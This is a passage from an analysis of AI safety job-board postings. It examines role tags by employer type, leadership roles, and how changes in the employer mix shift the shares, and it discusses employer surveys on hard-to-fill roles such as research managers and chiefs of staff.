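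Information security is the most common tag at AI companies, partly because the board's selection rules leave out most of these companies' vacancies outside security and safety. For example, if a company advertises 50 security jobs, 50 safety research jobs and 500 product jobs, and the board lists only the first two kinds, security makes up half of the company's listings but only about 8% of its vacancies. The 48.7% is therefore a poor guide to what AI companies hire for, although it fairly describes what a jobseeker would find on the board.

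The same rules help explain why only 42 of the AI companies' 645 postings (6.5%) have an operations tag, even though these companies employ many recruiters and accountants.

The AI Security Institute accounts for 215 of the 386 postings from public institutions. Of its postings, 54% have a research tag, 39% a policy tag and 33% a software engineering tag. Of the 171 postings from other public bodies, 75% have a policy tag, 40% a research tag and only 12% a software engineering tag. The combined figures therefore make software engineering jobs look much more common at other public bodies than they are.

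Outreach appears on 21% of nonprofit postings, compared with 7% of all postings in the file. Nonprofits posted 92 of the 253 outreach jobs. Research appears on 85.6% of university postings, which is unsurprising because the board would have no reason to list a university's ordinary administrative jobs.

None of these figures shows how the mix changed over time. The three-year total of 1,571 research postings could reflect either a fall or a rise in research's share. Roughly 1,200 of the 3,654 postings date from before June 2024 and 2,440 from after it. If 50% of the earlier postings had a research tag, the later share would be about 40%, a fall of ten points. If 30% did, the later share would be about 50%, a rise of twenty points.

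### Leadership roles

The analyst also looked at 349 leadership postings from 142 organizations. A posting counted as leadership if its title had a word such as "chief", "head", "director" or "founder", unless the job was assistant to someone with such a title.

| Tag | Share of leadership postings |
|---|---|
| Management | 52.4% |
| Operations | 35.5% |
| Policy | 33.8% |
| Strategy | 27.2% |
| Research | 8.6% |
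| Information security | 6% |
| Software engineering | 2.9% |

The analyst concludes that turning researchers into leaders is probably not the way to fill these jobs, but warns that many of the jobs may still need technical knowledge. The tags record only the main skills, so they could miss that need. For example, nearly half of the leadership postings have no management tag, although a director's job presumably involves management.

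The rule for choosing titles also leaves out most postings for people who lead research. The file has 148 postings tagged both research and management, but only about 30 leadership postings have a research tag, so at least 118 of the 148 are outside the leadership group. They probably have titles such as "research manager" or "team lead". The 8.6% therefore mainly covers jobs running organizations and departments, and includes few jobs running research teams.

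### How the mix can shift when no employer changes

The overall mix depends on which employers are advertising as well as on what each one wants. AI companies posted 38% of the jobs in the four groups, and 37.1% of their postings had a research tag. For the other three groups combined, the figure was 55.6%. Suppose AI companies' share of the postings rose from 38% to 58% while every type of employer kept advertising the same mix of jobs. The research share would become:

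(0.58 × 37.1%) + (0.42 × 55.6%) = 44.9%

Research's share would fall from 48.6% to about 45%, which on a chart would look as if employers were losing interest in research. Policy's share would fall more, from 28.5% to about 24%, because the gap between AI companies and other employers is wider for policy.

Even a 20-point rise in the AI companies' share lowers the research share by less than four points, so it could explain only a small part of a drop in research from 50% to 35%.

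Anyone with dated records can separate the two causes by splitting the postings into groups of employer and using this identity:

change in research share = Σ (change in group's share of postings × group's average research share) + Σ (group's average share of postings × change in its research share)

Each average is the midpoint between the two dates, and Σ means adding up the groups. The first sum is the effect of changes in each group's share of postings, and the second is the effect of changes in the mix of roles within each group. Suppose AI companies go from 38% to 58% of postings and raise their own research share from 37% to 40%, while all other employers' research share stays at 56%. The first sum is −3.5 points and the second is +1.4, so research's overall share falls by about two points even though it didn't fall in either group.

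The mix of employers on the board changes, as it did in early 2024. The number of roles also changes at different rates from company to company. Anthropic had 39 live roles on the board in the archived copy from June 2024 and 39 on 11 November 2026, while OpenAI's count rose from 16 to 28. These counts are from single days, but they show why a chart of "AI company jobs" should also show which companies posted them.

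Growth within organizations can have a similar effect. In early 2024, yams, Jones and colleagues interviewed 31 people for MATS, the research training programme, about whom technical safety teams wanted to hire. They described three types of researcher: "Iterators", who run experiments quickly on an existing line of research; "Connectors", who develop new lines of research; and "Amplifiers", who understand the research but are strongest at managing people and projects. Organizations with fewer than ten staff most wanted Iterators, while those with 10 to 30 most wanted Amplifiers. If many small groups grow past ten people in the same period, they will advertise more management jobs, even though the hiring preferences of groups at each size haven't changed.

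### What employers said in 2025 and 2026

When MATS Research conducted its 23 interviews in late 2025, employers still wanted Iterators. But most of the technical organizations expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years as AI took over more of the routine experimental work. Employers also wanted more Amplifiers, especially in governance and policy.

Those interviews also found a shortage of senior people to supervise new staff, which is an old problem. In CEA's 2019 survey, one respondent said their organization could hire more researchers if it could offer better guidance. Management and the capacity to train new staff were by far the most common constraints that respondents wrote in. Employers may therefore have been short of research managers throughout the period, not only since 2025.

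In 2025, 80,000 Hours surveyed 38 leaders about a wider range of jobs. Barnes (2025) reports in *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* that the hardest people to find were good chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers and European citizens who know about AI safety. The last two are not roles, so a count of jobs by role family would miss them. The survey's findings were less discouraging for junior applicants than those of the MATS interviews. 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025) reports that one to three years of relevant experience plus a short course or fellowship can be enough for many jobs, though not for technical AI research.

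Other sources agree about senior generalists, who can manage staff, run an organization and help set its strategy. *Scaling organisations making AI go well*, a career review, says experts regard these jobs as significant bottlenecks. 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* lists research managers, executives, founders and support staff. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* adds that employers often have to choose between experienced operators with little commitment to the field and committed people with little experience.

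This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the sources overlap. The list of overlooked roles came from a conversation with Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS and worked on both sets of MATS interviews. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* relies heavily, by its own account, on Kidd and MATS for everything except grantmaking. A Rethink Priorities survey at a 2024 meeting of effective altruism leaders is more independent, but it had only 25 respondents and covered the whole movement, not just AI safety. Respondents expected leadership and strategy skills to be the most valuable to recruit.

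The prediction about junior technical work is harder to check against postings. Organizations told MATS Research they expected that within two to five years they would need fewer juniors for technical tasks. They said junior engineers often accepted badly designed AI-written code, which created work for others, while experienced engineers could spot it. In 2023 and 2024, however, 80,000 Hours found that jobs for people with one to nine years of experience were the most common AI postings and had grown the most.

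By June 2026, only 6% of the roles in AIS Hiring Snapshot were clearly open to early-career applicants. This may not reflect the predicted decline, because the snapshot covers far fewer employers than 80,000 Hours and relies on titles and stated requirements, while 80,000 Hours staff label each job's experience level themselves. A fair test would apply one of these methods to the same employers in both years and look at technical jobs separately.

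### Why a role can be hard to fill but uncommon

The jobs that employers say they struggle to fill can be a small part of all the jobs they advertise. Grantmaking is an extreme case. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that funders find AI safety grantmakers difficult to hire, and it cites an estimate that only 30 to 60 people worldwide do this work. If every funder doubled its grantmaking team in one year, that would create 30 to 60 openings, equal to 2% to 5% of the AI jobs that the 80,000 Hours board listed in 2024.

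Research has many postings but, at least at the junior level, even more candidates. The board's file contains about 520 research postings a year. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* forecasts that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish technical research fellowships in 2026, several times the number of postings. Some postings cover more than one hire, and some fellows will return to university or take other work, but research can be the most common tag while most junior researchers still face strong competition.

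Employers can struggle to fill a job even when many people apply. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports anecdotes of some generalist jobs that drew hundreds of applicants, almost none of whom met the employer's expectations. An employer can therefore be right that suitable candidates are scarce even when applicants are right that the role is overcrowded.

Hard-to-fill jobs also make up a larger share of the jobs open on a given day than of a year's postings, because they stay open longer. Suppose employers advertise 100 research jobs and ten chief of staff jobs during a year. If each research job takes six weeks to fill and each chief of staff job takes six months, about 12 research jobs and five chief of staff jobs will be open on an average day. Chief of staff jobs would make up 9% of the year's openings but 30% of those open on an average day. An employer who thinks about current vacancies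 when answering a survey could easily overestimate how many hard-to-fill jobs there are.

Some shortages would not appear in the mix of roles. A senior research manager and a new graduate both belong to the research family, so employers could switch from hiring one to hiring the other while research stayed at 43% of postings. To detect that change, an analyst would have to count the postings in each role family by level of experience, using the same employers and rules every year.
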